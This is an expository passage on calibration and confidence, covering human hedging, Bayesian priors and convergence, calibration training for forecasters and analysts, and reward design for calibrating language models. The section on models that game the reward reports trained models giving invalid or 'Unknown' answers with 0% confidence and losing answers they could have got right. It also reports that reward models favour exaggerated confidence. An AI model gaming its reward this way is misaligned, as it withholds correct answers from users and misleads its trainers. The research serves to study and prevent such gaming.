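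Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should express uncertainty more as people do. People differ in the hedges they use, but each person tends to use them consistently. People also adapt to what a listener knows and how much is at stake, and can explain why they are unsure. When nobody can calculate a precise probability, hedging in words may also be more honest than giving a percentage. In a survey of 53 publications, Ulmer and colleagues found that most methods produced only numbers, while just 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer.

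People often hedge for reasons unrelated to whether a claim is true, such as politeness to monarchs, so imitating all human hedging would make models less informative. Ulmer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking for consistency across conversations, which current models lack. But even if a model were perfectly consistent, its readers would disagree about what "likely" means. When a decision depends on the difference between 70% and 90%, the experiments on the IPCC's phrases support giving the number.

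### How preference training raises stated confidence

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to assign higher scores to the answers they prefer. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of two answers, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Since listeners tend to favour confident speakers, this training could teach it to sound sure.

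In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models, which are now old, consistently preferred the copy with the higher rating, even when raters had rejected the answer.

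A reward of this kind, unlike the Brier score, gives the chatbot no reason to report its actual chance of being right. Suppose the reward is $R=a+bc$, where $a$ depends on the quality of the answer, $c$ is the stated confidence and $b$ is positive. Raising $c$ raises the reward, so the chatbot does best by claiming complete confidence in every answer.

Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training. The models' confidence ratings were spread over the scale before training and clustered near the top afterwards. Correcting the reward model's bias reduced calibration error, which supports the view that the bias had helped cause the error.

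The bias may have arisen because reward models generalised from a preference for confident prose. It probably didn't come from raters comparing explicit confidence ratings, because the usual training data contain few of them. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with phrases like "I'm certain", and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training on such scores favours plain statements, which on Williamson's view present the speaker as knowing that what they say is true.

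The early evidence is mixed. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that preference training made token probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of stated numbers. Preference training also can't be the only source of exaggerated ratings, because many of the smaller base models that Zhang and colleagues tested already gave ratings clustered around 8 or 10. Some of the exaggeration must come from the text that models are first trained on.

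## How prior assumptions create both confidence and bias

An honest speaker can still be overconfident if the credence they report is too high. Every credence depends partly on a prior, meaning the credences or assumptions a reasoner brings to the evidence. A strong prior makes a reasoner more confident, and it also pulls their conclusion towards what they assumed, whether or not the assumption was right.

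### Ten patients and two priors

Suppose a treatment works for 3 of the first 10 patients who try it, and two doctors, Ana and Ben, want to know its true success rate, θ. If the patients are independent and all have the same chance of success, the probability of this result is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)^7$. The result is 2.3 times as probable at a rate of 0.3 as at a rate of 0.5. How confident a doctor should be in either rate also depends on how likely the doctor thought each one was beforehand. A doctor who started out thinking 0.5 was ten times as likely as 0.3 should still think 0.5 is more than four times as likely after seeing the result.

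Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, the credence after the evidence, by multiplying the prior for each rate by the probability of the evidence at that rate. The arithmetic is easy if the prior has the form Beta(a, b), which is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. After $r$ successes in $n$ trials, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). Its mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ are

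$$m=\frac{a+r}{a+b+n},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{a+b+n+1}} .$$

Ana has no experience with such treatments and uses the flat prior Beta(1,1), under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Ben knows of a similar treatment that worked for most patients. He uses Beta(40,10), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen 40 successes and 10 failures.

| | Before any trials | After 3 of 10 | After 300 of 1,000 |
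|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.33 ± 0.13 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Ben, Beta(40,10) | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |

After ten patients, Ben is much surer than Ana. His estimate is also much closer than hers if the true rate is 0.8, but if the true rate is 0.3, his estimate is off by 0.42, about seven times his own standard deviation.

Ana's flat prior is an assumption too. It gives a 29% chance that the recovery rate is above 0.71, the rate at which two patients in a row have an even chance of both recovering. Someone whose prior was flat over the chance of two recoveries in a row would give the same claim 50%. Frequentist confidence intervals don't assign credences to the rate, but they still assume that patients' outcomes are independent and that each patient has the same chance of recovery.

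### Bias and variance

Imagine repeating the ten-patient trial many times at the same true rate. The expected squared error of an estimate $\hat\theta$ splits into two parts:

$$E[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2]=\underbrace{(E[\hat\theta]-\theta)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{E[(\hat\theta-E[\hat\theta])^2]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

To derive this, write the error as $(\hat\theta-E[\hat\theta])+(E[\hat\theta]-\theta)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero.

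| True rate | Doctor | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Ana | 0.0025 | 0.0111 | 0.0136 |
| 0.8 | Ben | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.3 | Ana | 0.0011 | 0.0146 | 0.0157 |
| 0.3 | Ben | 0.1736 | 0.0006 | 0.1742 |

Ben's prior makes his variance 25 times smaller than Ana's in both cases, because ten new patients can't change his estimate much. But it also gives his estimate a bias of $(40-50\theta)/(n+50)$, which is zero only if the true rate is 0.8. With ten patients, his expected error is lower than Ana's if the true rate is between about 0.65 and 0.92, and higher otherwise. Neither doctor can calculate their bias, since it depends on the rate they are trying to estimate.

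### When shared evidence outweighs the prior

After 300 successes in 1,000 trials, Ana and Ben nearly agree. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about how this happens. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two reasoners' priors over an endless stream of observations, and let $P_n$ and $Q_n$ be their credences after seeing the first $n$. Measure their disagreement by the largest gap between their credences in any event $A$:

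$$d_n=\sup_A\lvert P_n(A)-Q_n(A)\rvert .$$

The theorem requires that the reasoners see the same evidence and that this evidence eventually settle every question they have credences about. It also requires absolute continuity, which means that if $Q$ gives an event zero probability, so does $P$. Then the reasoner with prior $P$ is certain that $d_n$ will shrink to zero. If absolute continuity holds in both directions, both reasoners are certain of this. It fails in both directions if, for example, one doctor is sure that the rate is exactly 0.8 and another is sure that it is exactly 0.3. Their $d_n$ stays at 1 however many patients they see.

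Convergence in this sense can be slow. After 1,000 patients, Ana is about 79% confident that the rate is below 0.312 and Ben only about 21%, even though their estimates of the rate differ by only two points. The largest gap between their probabilities would take around 100,000 patients to shrink to 7 points. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a similar case with the priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1) and a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, the largest gap fell from 99 points to 23.

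The theorem doesn't strictly apply to that coin, because its guarantee allows exceptions that have zero probability under the prior. Both priors are continuous, so each gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 0.65. QuantEcon explains that a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, covers coins with a fixed rate.

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity, the condition that one reasoner gives zero probability to everything the other does. Over a continuous range, every prior has to give some possibilities zero probability, and no general principle determines which. Under their weaker condition, a reasoner can be certain only that the two will either reach agreement or polarize.

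Shared evidence can also move reasonable people's opinions further apart in the short run. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts consider an election between two parties, each with two candidates in its primary. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the other gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and its rival the stronger one, and lowers their estimate to 1/3. The second thinks the party has picked the strongest of the four candidates, and raises theirs to 2/3.

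Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, either. If Ana and Ben both wrongly assume that patients are independent, more data may lead the doctors to agree without correcting the mistake.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Suppose a doctor assumes nothing about how patients resemble each other and treats every possible sequence of successes and failures as equally likely. Whatever the first ten results were, half of the possible continuations begin with a success. Any method of predicting the eleventh result is therefore right half the time on average, even if it always predicts the opposite of what the pattern so far suggests.

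In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this for machine learning, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. They show that every learning algorithm has the same accuracy on cases it hasn't seen, when that accuracy is averaged equally over all possible ways of labelling the whole set of cases.

Ana gives every success rate the same probability, which is different from giving every sequence of outcomes the same probability. If all sequences are equally likely, the chance that the first ten patients all recover is 1 in 1,024, and if they do, the chance for the next patient is still 50%. This assumption rules out learning because it makes past results irrelevant to future ones. With Ana's prior, the chance of ten recoveries is 1 in 11, and afterwards the chance for the next patient is 11/12.

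The theorems therefore don't show that all algorithms do equally well in the actual world. They would show this only if we had reason to weigh patternless worlds as heavily as the theorems' average does. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that the sceptical reading assumes algorithms are driven purely by data. Many standard algorithms also need a model as input, such as the assumption of a constant success rate. Learning theory can justify using an algorithm relative to that model, but this leaves open whether anything can justify the model itself.

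### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid showed that a reasoner's prior also determines how well calibrated they expect to be. Imagine a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. A critic selects days to check, using any rule that relies only on information available when the forecast was made. The rule could be "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days that follow a wet day". Let $\bar P_n$ be the average forecast on the first $n$ selected days, and $f_n$ the fraction of those days on which it rained. If the rule goes on selecting days for ever, the forecaster must be certain that

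$$f_n-\bar P_n\to 0 .$$

The proof starts from each day's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Given what the forecaster knows beforehand, the error has mean zero and variance at most 1/4. Dividing the error on the $i$-th selected day by $i$ and adding up the results gives a total whose variance is at most $\tfrac14(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots)=\pi^2/24$, or about 0.41, and with probability 1 this total converges to a finite limit. A standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

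This argument requires only that the forecaster be coherent, meaning that their credences obey the laws of probability, so it applies even if their prior is absurd. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane points out that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. That person is as certain of being calibrated as any meteorologist.

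A less absurd prior can also fail. Suppose a forecaster uses Ana's prior for rain, so that after $r$ wet days out of $n$ the next forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. In fact, it rains on 60% of days that follow a wet day and 17% of days that follow a dry one, or about 30% of days overall. The forecasts approach 30% and look well calibrated over all days, but they are far too low after wet days, even though the forecaster was certain they would be calibrated on those days too.

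Dawid thought this certainty was a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and for years the temperature has exceeded the median on 80% of days. The sensible response is to raise the medians. But the forecaster already had this record when choosing the latest median, so a coherent forecaster must still give the temperature a 50% chance of exceeding it and dismiss the record as a fluke. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own priors as tentatively as they would treat forecasting software and replace them when they fail, even though doing so is incoherent.

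Kadane replied that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. He also noted that nobody could write down how they would respond to every possible future observation. If so, someone who recalibrates may just be correcting a rough approximation to their prior. Dawid had wondered whether any coherent prior was immune to miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is.

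### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this kind of certainty is arrogant ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He imagines a reasoner who sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the string is periodic, meaning it repeats the same block forever. No finite number of digits can settle the question.

Suppose the reasoner is open-minded, meaning that whatever digits they have seen, some further digits would make them think the string is probably periodic, and others would make them think it probably isn't. Then for some strings, they will never settle on an answer. Such a string repeats a pattern until the reasoner thinks it is probably periodic, breaks the pattern until they change their mind, then repeats a longer pattern, and so on. Closed-minded reasoners can also fail, because the digits they have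 seen when they stop changing their minds could still belong to either kind of string.

Every method, Bayesian or not, fails on some strings. Belot objects that Bayesians must give zero probability to the entire set of strings on which they would fail. For an open-minded reasoner, these strings are also "typical" in a topological sense. If two players build a string by taking turns adding a finite block of digits, the second player can always ensure that the reasoner fails on the finished string. Belot shows that calibration failures are typical in the same sense for someone who makes a daily snow forecast.

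Belot argues that the strings shouldn't be dismissed as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that life is a dream, because ordinary observation would eventually rule out every false hypothesis about the string, which isn't so for sceptical scenarios. He also doesn't think rationality forbids open-mindedness. For example, someone who studies a possibly chaotic physical system may reasonably believe that no finite set of measurements would prove it periodic.

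Several replies question whether "typical" strings should worry anyone. In the topological sense, it is also typical for the share of ones to swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, because any finite string can be extended by a block long enough to move the share either way. A fair coin has zero probability of producing such a string. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) argues that Belot's conditions are self-defeating because they require extreme credences about the long-run behaviour of frequencies. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) identifies several classes of problem in which Bayesian success is typical even in the topological sense, though failure can be typical in sufficiently complex problems.

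In *Bayesian Humility*, Adam Elga replies by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. The convergence theorems that Belot uses depend on this rule, and without it a Bayesian may doubt that they will reach the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2021) objects that these supposedly modest credences are hardly modest in the ordinary sense, because they can have a positive probability of converging to certainty in something false.

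Simon Huttegger defends the reasoner's certainty of reaching the truth. He argues that the reasoner will, in the limit, have made every observation, so expecting to know the truth about those observations is a minimal requirement for learning from experience. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against Bayesians with precise credences but thinks it doesn't neatly extend to those with imprecise ones, such as "between 20% and 40%".

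The replies weaken Belot's suggestion that we should expect failure, but they don't show that a reasoner's certainty of long-run calibration is evidence of calibration now. Ben is also certain that he will be calibrated in the long run, yet if the true rate is 0.3, his forecast after ten patients is likely to be about 40 percentage points too high.

### Beliefs about the world and habits of speech in language models

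A language model can have a prior like Ben's, such as an assumption about how much American adults weigh. It can also have a habit of stating a particular confidence level, such as 90%, whatever the question. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, call the distribution of these stated levels a "confidence prior". It is not a belief about the world, so the habit may persist even when the model is given facts that should change its assumption about weight.

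Wang and colleagues had three small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, answer a large set of mathematics questions ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated confidence levels clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, other small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

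The models' internal signals are less uniform. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same questions and found that the stated numbers were 25 to 60 points higher on average. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 different confidence values on any of four sets of questions. The researchers then averaged the numbers the model might have written, weighting each by its probability. For example, a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "60" gives 81. These averages took at least 630 different values per set and contained useful information that the probability of the answer alone did not.

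A habit of this kind can persist despite training that penalises it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and subtracting a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. Afterwards, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They explain this with a formula. If a model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, earning an expected reward of $u_i$ for it and $J$ on average, training pushes it towards that value with strength

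$$\pi_i(u_i-J).$$

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, but says "90%" on 98% of its attempts and "40%" on the other 2%. Training then pushes it towards "40%" about 13 times more weakly than if it said each number half the time, because it gets little feedback on a number it rarely says.

The model's resolution on mathematics tests rose from 0.72 to 0.82, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they describe it as merely shifting between a few favourite values. But when they first taught the model to use the whole scale and then repeated the training, its ECE on those tests was 0.086 instead of 0.145. Its accuracy was only two points higher, so most of the improvement seems to have come from how it reported its confidence. Personas also change a model's stated confidence but not its accuracy, which again suggests that habit affects the confidence a model reports.

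In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested models' beliefs about the world by asking for probability distributions over 178 quantities. These came from data on US health, jobs and company finance, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. The researchers chose most of the criteria for these groups at random, so the answers were unlikely to be in the training text. For comparison, they estimated each quantity from a few randomly sampled people, jobs or companies, starting from a nearly flat prior.

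Ben gave his prior the weight of about 50 patients. The priors from the models, which are now old, were worth about five observations on average. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the estimate from five observations on 74% of the health quantities, 51% of the finance quantities and 37% of the job quantities. It beat the estimate from 30 observations on 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively. The finance result probably stayed the same because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes even an average of 30 companies unreliable.

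Inaccurate priors still helped when combined with data. Renda and colleagues found that updating o4-mini's prior on five observations beat updating a nearly flat prior on the same observations about 70% of the time in all three fields. After 30 observations, o4-mini's prior still helped with jobs and finance but made almost no difference for health.

The models were less good at judging how reliable their own priors were. With a calibrated bell curve, 80% of true values fall within about 1.3 standard deviations of the estimate. On the finance quantities, even the best models were overconfident, and it took three standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values. They tended to be underconfident about the job quantities. Wider distributions were a good sign of larger errors only in the health data. Changing the instructions, or asking for percentiles instead of a mean and standard deviation,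 made no important difference.

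## Whether calibrated confidence can be learned

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of people with well-calibrated confidence. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported on American programmes in which forecasters gave their own probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures, and concluded that forecasters can do both reliably. The temperature result is more surprising, because most people do badly when they have to give a range. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, by the same researchers, describes one such experiment, in which four experienced forecasters at the US National Weather Service attached probabilities to temperature ranges, using variable-width ranges in one method and fixed-width ranges in the other.

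Weather forecasters answer much the same question every day, soon find out whether they were right, and can't dispute the result. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, name experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors as other well-calibrated groups, and both also get prompt feedback. Their calibration doesn't prove that the feedback taught them anything, since people who bet badly may stop going to the races. Experiments that test people before and after training are better evidence of learning.

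### What training changes in people

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them comprehensive feedback after each session. Their judgements improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

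People who learn that quickly have probably learned something simple. Someone who discovers that their "90%" answers are right 75% of the time can say "75%" from then on, without getting any better at telling which answers are doubtful. In the same way, relabelling gave respondent C the same stated confidence as respondent A, who said 60% about everything.

Kelly and Mandel's results support this reading. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three or four hours. In one exercise for checking a 90% range, you imagine choosing between a prize if the truth lies inside your range and a spin of a wheel with a 90% chance of winning a prize. If you prefer the wheel, your range is too narrow. The course also teaches people to start with extremely wide ranges and to think of reasons they might be wrong. The test questions were about the populations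 of large cities. Half asked for a 90% range, and half asked whether a statement was true, with a confidence from 50% to 100%.

The analysts were overconfident on the ranges before the course and better calibrated afterward, but they started out underconfident on the true-or-false statements and became even more underconfident. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at monitoring what they knew.

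A test could easily miss this. Suppose an analyst is 15 points overconfident on ranges and 5 points underconfident on true-or-false statements, and a course lowers their confidence by 10 points on everything. A test with only ranges would show the error falling by two-thirds, from 15 points to 5, but the error on true-or-false statements would have tripled, from 5 points to 15.

Other studies differ on how well training transfers to new subjects. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* found that general training improved people's calibration on general questions but helped only a little on questions about petroleum engineering. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* had more encouraging results. In it, 153 business students made 52 predictions about American football over 11 weeks, and less than half an hour of generic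 training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The study was exploratory and relied on matching comparable students, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In 1982, Kadane and Lichtenstein had suggested that training people to be calibrated might be a mistake.

### Three years of geopolitical forecasts

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years on 344 questions, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. The agency graded the team's forecasts with the Brier score.

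The researchers gave some forecasters about an hour of training. They advised them to look at how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions (including their own at different times), and use statistical models where suitable. They also warned them about both overconfidence and excessive caution.

Overall, the forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, mostly on their most confident forecasts. Training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with working in an online team reduced it to 1 point. As information about an event came in, confidence rose at about the same rate as accuracy. In other analyses of the project, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that training and teamwork both improved accuracy, and Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training improved Brier scores, a measure of accuracy, by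 6% to 11% over four years.

"Halved" makes the effect sound larger than it was, because there was so little overconfidence to remove. In Dorst's city study, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 12 points. Most of the good calibration in the tournament must therefore have come from something other than the hour of training. Moore and colleagues contrast their volunteers with the persistently overconfident political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier long-term study. Those experts had no rewards for accuracy, no practice with probability scales and no prompt, unambiguous feedback. But people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament and keep at it for months also differ from political experts in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much these conditions mattered.

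Still, the training's effects lasted for months and applied to questions on many subjects, which is more than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results would suggest. This may be partly because the training gave advice on how to form a credence as well as how to report one. For example, a forecaster who checks how often governments have left currency unions will raise some forecasts and lower others, by different amounts.

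Weather forecasting, bridge, betting and the tournament all involve repeated questions, prompt outcomes and clear scoring. Intelligence analysts seldom have these advantages in their ordinary work. Kelly and Mandel report that analysts rarely get timely feedback, and that an analysis of more than 2,000 of the analysts' forecasts found underconfidence. Related work found that the underconfidence was worst where analysts probably faced the most pressure to account for their judgements. Prompt outcomes are not enough to produce good calibration if people are rewarded for something else. Van Zant's stock advisers learned their results after every round, but they were trying to impress a client and stayed overconfident.

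In training, language models answer many thousands of questions, and a program immediately scores each answer by a clear rule. What they learn about confidence therefore depends largely on what the scoring rewards.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards are not enough

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers. The target was the model's actual accuracy on each kind of arithmetic problem, so if it got 30% of one kind right, it learned to say 30% for that kind. Most later work uses reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each question many times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earned more reward.

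The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same for a wrong answer however certain the model sounds. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, so the model seemed to have become better calibrated.

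The model's confidence had gone up. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), which gives about 93% before training and about 100% afterwards. The ECE fell only because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Average confidence on these questions, calculated the same way, also rose from about 93% to about 100%.

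This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, whereas the reward models in Leng and colleagues' study gave higher scores to exaggerated confidence. Something else about the training must therefore have raised the model's confidence. Training may have favoured reasoning that commits firmly to an answer, and the model may then have rated its confidence to match, but the experiment doesn't test this. The effect also depends on the model. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the same training raised the ECE on unfamiliar questions only from 0.28 to 0.29.

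### A reward for accuracy and calibration together

Damani and colleagues propose a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one,

$$R=y-(q-y)^2 .$$

An obvious worry is that the two parts of the reward will conflict. A model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. To see why this doesn't pay, work out the expected reward. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2=2q-q^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

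$$p(2q-q^2)-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2 .$$

For any answer, stating confidence $q=p$ earns the most, $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it has two candidate answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. If it states those chances as its confidence, the answers earn 0.49 and 0.16 on average. Claiming 100% confidence in the better answer earns only 0.40, and giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing.

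The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest report has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and it is much easier to give an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without the correctness term, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and ended up with zero accuracy and a perfect ECE.

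Not every proper scoring rule can take the place of the Brier score. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward for an honest report is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer that is sure to be wrong scores 0, but an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores $0.5-0.693$ on average, or about −0.19. The average score is lowest, at −0.31, when the chance is 27%. An honest attempt scores above 0 on average only when its chance of being right is above about 65%, so on harder questions the model does better by being wrong on purpose.

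A right answer given with almost no confidence gets the largest calibration penalty, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence gets almost none. The bonus for being right has to make up for that gap. A bonus of 1 is just enough with the Brier penalty, which is never more than 1, but no fixed bonus is enough with the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit.

### Models that game the reward

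Damani and colleagues first saw this failure in a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a random process with five possible outcomes, then had to either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Trained with the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave the invalid answer nearly every time. Trained with the Brier penalty, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this collapse, and accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the Brier penalty.

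Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that it isn't. They trained three small models with a range of rewards. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, on a version of HotpotQA with some of the passages removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
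| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty makes the expected reward $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$, the chance of being right, is below 50%. As expected, the model gave up mainly on hard questions, losing more than half of its right answers on those and about a sixth on the easy ones. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly honest and calibrated, but the model lost right answers it could otherwise have given.

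The theory predicts which rewards are risky better than it predicts how a model will respond to them. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier penalty had almost no effect on accuracy, even for hard problems. On another, the model gave up altogether, including on a group of problems where it got 53% right with the ordinary reward. Its chance of solving some of those problems must have been well above the 50% threshold.

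Tan and colleagues also work out that a safe scheme must reward honest confidence and must reward a right answer at least as much as a wrong one, even when the stated confidence is close to zero. A logarithmic penalty can meet the second condition if it is small enough and the stated confidence can't get too close to 0% or 100%. In their tests, cutting the penalty to about a fifth of its usual size stopped the gaming.

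Within the safe group, developers can still choose which kind of error to penalize more. The Brier penalty treats confidence that is 20 points too high and confidence that is 20 points too low equally. Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalized one direction more than the other, and the models they trained tended to err in the less penalized direction, except for one whose many badly formatted answers distorted the result. A developer of medical software might prefer a reward that makes the model slightly too cautious.

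However, a safe reward doesn't guarantee good learning, because the proofs show which behaviour earns the highest reward but not whether training will find it. On the mathematics problems where doubling the penalty made the model give up, the most cautious safe reward reduced accuracy on the easiest group from 53% to 33%.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained their main RLCR model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both essential passages from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. After answering, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. In the table, a resolution of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative.

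| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Resolution | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

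RLCR almost eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. ECE rose only to 0.09 when the researchers prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis. The model rewarded only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when they prompted it to write one.

About six-sevenths of RLCR's improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA could have been achieved without assessing individual questions. The correctness-only model answered 63% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.37. Giving 63% confidence for every answer would have lowered its score to $0.63\times0.37$, or about 0.23. RLCR scored 0.21.

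The remaining error on unfamiliar tasks is large. An ECE of 0.21 is less than half the figure for correctness-only training, but it means that stated confidence differed from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The Brier score on these tasks was also 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving 50% confidence. When the researchers sampled several mutually exclusive answers to one question, the model's confidences were often inconsistent, adding up to more than 100%.

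The correctness-only model appeared well calibrated on one unfamiliar test, CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The model always stated confidence between 85% and 100%, and every method happened to get about 90% of the test's questions right.

The results held for other small models, though not equally well. For OLMo-2-7B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, so most of the error remained even on the task used for training. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the same kind of reward suggests this may be because the model rarely states low confidence and so gets too little feedback on it.

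### Training needs examples of doubt

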